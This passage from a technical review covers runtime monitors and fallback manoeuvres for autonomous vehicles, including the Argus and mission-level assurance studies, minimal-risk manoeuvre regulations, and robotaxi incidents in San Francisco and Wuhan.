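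The guarantee holds only if the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, so a fail-safe trajectory may lead into a cyclist the perception system has missed. A failure predictor that recognizes signs of poor perception could help. The guarantee also covers only lawful behaviour by other road users. If another driver runs a red light, the car may crash without being legally responsible, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that the fail-safe manoeuvre itself might cause a collision in such cases.

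*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that gentle fail-safe braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the car must predict further ahead. Other road users could reach a larger area in that time, so the verifier rejects ordinary plans more often. The paper uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise. It also notes that a full stop is not a safe state if the car is crossing another lane.

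Later systems build the emergency plan into the main decision process. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), every component that proposes a manoeuvre must also supply a fail-safe trajectory that the system can switch to if the manoeuvre proves too risky.

### Argus and end-to-end planners

*ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied the Simplex idea to end-to-end planners. Argus steers around the hazard and then returns control, whereas in RiskMonitor's braking test the car braked until the end of the run.

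At each frame, Argus predicts the movements of the car and nearby road users over the next three seconds. To allow for errors, it enlarges their outlines the further ahead it predicts, up to 130% of the original size for the car and 200% for other vehicles. It records a collision hazard if the predicted outlines overlap and the predicted collision is no further away than it was in the previous frame. It also checks whether the car will fail to stop at a stop signal or has stalled where it should not have stopped.

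In the setting that worked best with the planner UniAD, Argus takes over only when four of the latest five frames contain the same collision or stop-signal hazard. It gives control back after 20 frames without a hazard.

The fallback first plots a route around stationary obstacles. It then sets the speed with the intelligent driver model, a common formula for following another vehicle:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (s* / s)²]

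s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v₀ is the desired speed, s the gap ahead, s₀ the minimum gap, T the desired time gap, Δv the closing speed, a the maximum acceleration and b the comfortable braking rate. Argus applies the formula to every road user the car might hit and to stop signals, then uses the lowest resulting speed.

The team tested Argus with three planners on the Bench2Drive routes. In the columns marked "exact", Argus received the true positions of other road users instead of estimating them from camera images.

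| Planner | Routes completed without a violation: alone | With Argus | With Argus, exact | Collisions per km: alone | With Argus | With Argus, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

Argus roughly halved the collisions. About four per kilometre remained even with exact positions, so better perception alone would not fix the rest.

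The 150% average improvement in driving score reported in the abstract is misleading because it averages a 54% gain on Bench2Drive with a 247% gain on a set of much longer routes, where the planners started with scores below 1 out of 100. On those longer routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11, and no planner completed any route successfully with or without Argus.

On average, 64% of the takeovers were necessary, and Argus missed about 6% of the violations. A takeover counted as necessary if it came within three seconds before a violation, but the paper does not make clear how the team matched takeovers with violations that they had prevented. The benefit of the correct takeovers evidently outweighed the harm from the unnecessary ones, at least on routes with many staged hazards.

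In a test on ten routes, acting on a single hazardous frame gave 100% recall and 30% precision. Requiring eight of ten frames to be hazardous raised precision to 60% but halved recall.

Two details make the results hard to transfer to a real car. With camera images, each hazard check took about 365 milliseconds, so four checks would take about 1.5 seconds, half of the three-second prediction. The fallback's settings also include a maximum acceleration of 11 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 20 m/s², which is more than an ordinary car's tyres can deliver. Wang, Lu and colleagues argue that their fallback mathematically rules out rear-end collisions with the vehicles it follows, but this assumes accurate perception and vehicle dynamics.

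### Commands that are safe now but cannot finish the trip

A car can drive without risking a collision and still enter a closed road or take a detour too long for its battery. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) presents a framework that checks whether a command would have such consequences before the car carries it out.

A mission in this framework consists of required checkpoints, a goal, restricted areas and a remaining fuel budget. For each command, the monitor simulates the next H steps. It accepts the command only if every predicted state is both safe (far enough from other vehicles and the road's edge) and feasible (the car can still complete the mission). Otherwise it rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

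Tsai and Hariri injected faults into the commands in highway-env, a simple driving simulator, and ran each method 108 times. Missions succeeded in 44% of runs without a monitor and 73% with their monitor. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety also reached 44% and detected none of the mission faults. That outcome was certain because the safety monitor received no information about checkpoints or restricted areas, but it shows that collision checks alone cannot replace a check of the whole trip.

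The benefit depended on looking far enough ahead:

| Steps predicted | Success with faults | Feasible commands rejected in fault-free runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1% |
| 2 | 54% | 2% |
| 4 | 72% | 8% |
| 6 | 73% | 11% |
| 8 | 73% | 2% |

Tsai and Hariri recommend four steps as the best compromise. The rejection rates are too uncertain to support a precise choice, because there were apparently only six runs per setting (the success rates reported for the fault-free runs are all multiples of one sixth).

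The fallback was active in all 30 missions that still failed. Dense traffic contributed to 21 of these failures, and late or missing detection to only nine. A better response would therefore have helped more than a better alarm. The Argus experiments support this. On ten test routes, replacing the full fallback with the plain car-following formula cut UniAD's driving score from 84 to 53, even though the alarm stayed the same.

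### What the rules require

Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, the system first asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it starts a minimal-risk manoeuvre. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before doing so, unless the vehicle or the system has a severe failure. The car then switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². For an event the system knows about in advance, such as the end of a motorway, it must make the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

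At 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows, the car travels 361 metres in the ten seconds, then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. It needs 19 seconds of warning and more than half a kilometre of clear road. None of the main predictors has been shown to warn that early, so they could support only the emergency manoeuvres that the regulation allows when a collision is imminent, or an earlier, gentler reduction in speed.

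The international standard ISO 23793-1 (2024) provides a framework for minimal-risk manoeuvres and specifies two basic ones. In a straight stop, the vehicle brakes without steering to follow the lane. In an in-lane stop, it follows the lane while braking.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulation for fully automated driving systems, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that these systems must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting its performance in use. Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data. These records could provide the failure examples needed to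 train predictors, if regulators or companies release them.

WAM expected the regulation to enter into force in about a month, while a summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) lists Canada, China, the European Union, Japan, the UK and the United States among the markets that have endorsed it. China is already drafting mandatory national standards based on the regulation, with more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

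### When stopping or pulling over does harm

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Its software had misclassified the impact as a side collision, so it followed its programmed response of leaving the traffic lane, when staying stopped would have been safer.

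In other cases, the stop itself caused the trouble. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped during a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan because of what the police called a system malfunction. Some stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out. One saw an on-screen message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. The police reported no injuries.

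Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's Wuhan fleet at more than 1,000 driverless cars, while the Los Angeles Times mentions only hundreds. Either way, a stop that is reasonable for one car can block a city's roads when a hundred cars stop at once, and the staff responsible for rescuing them then get a hundred calls at the same time. A safety assessment that treats each stop as an independent event would miss this risk.

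A stopped car can also create a new problem by waiting. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours, as Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*. Each minute of waiting was safe in itself, but it used up charge the cars needed to leave. A monitor like Tsai and Hariri's, which tracks the remaining budget, could in principle have sent the cars off the road earlier, if traffic had left them a way out.

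Situations that an automated vehicle has no script to handle are hard to list in advance. Waymo has expanded to 15 US cities, and its cars keep encountering such situations, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).
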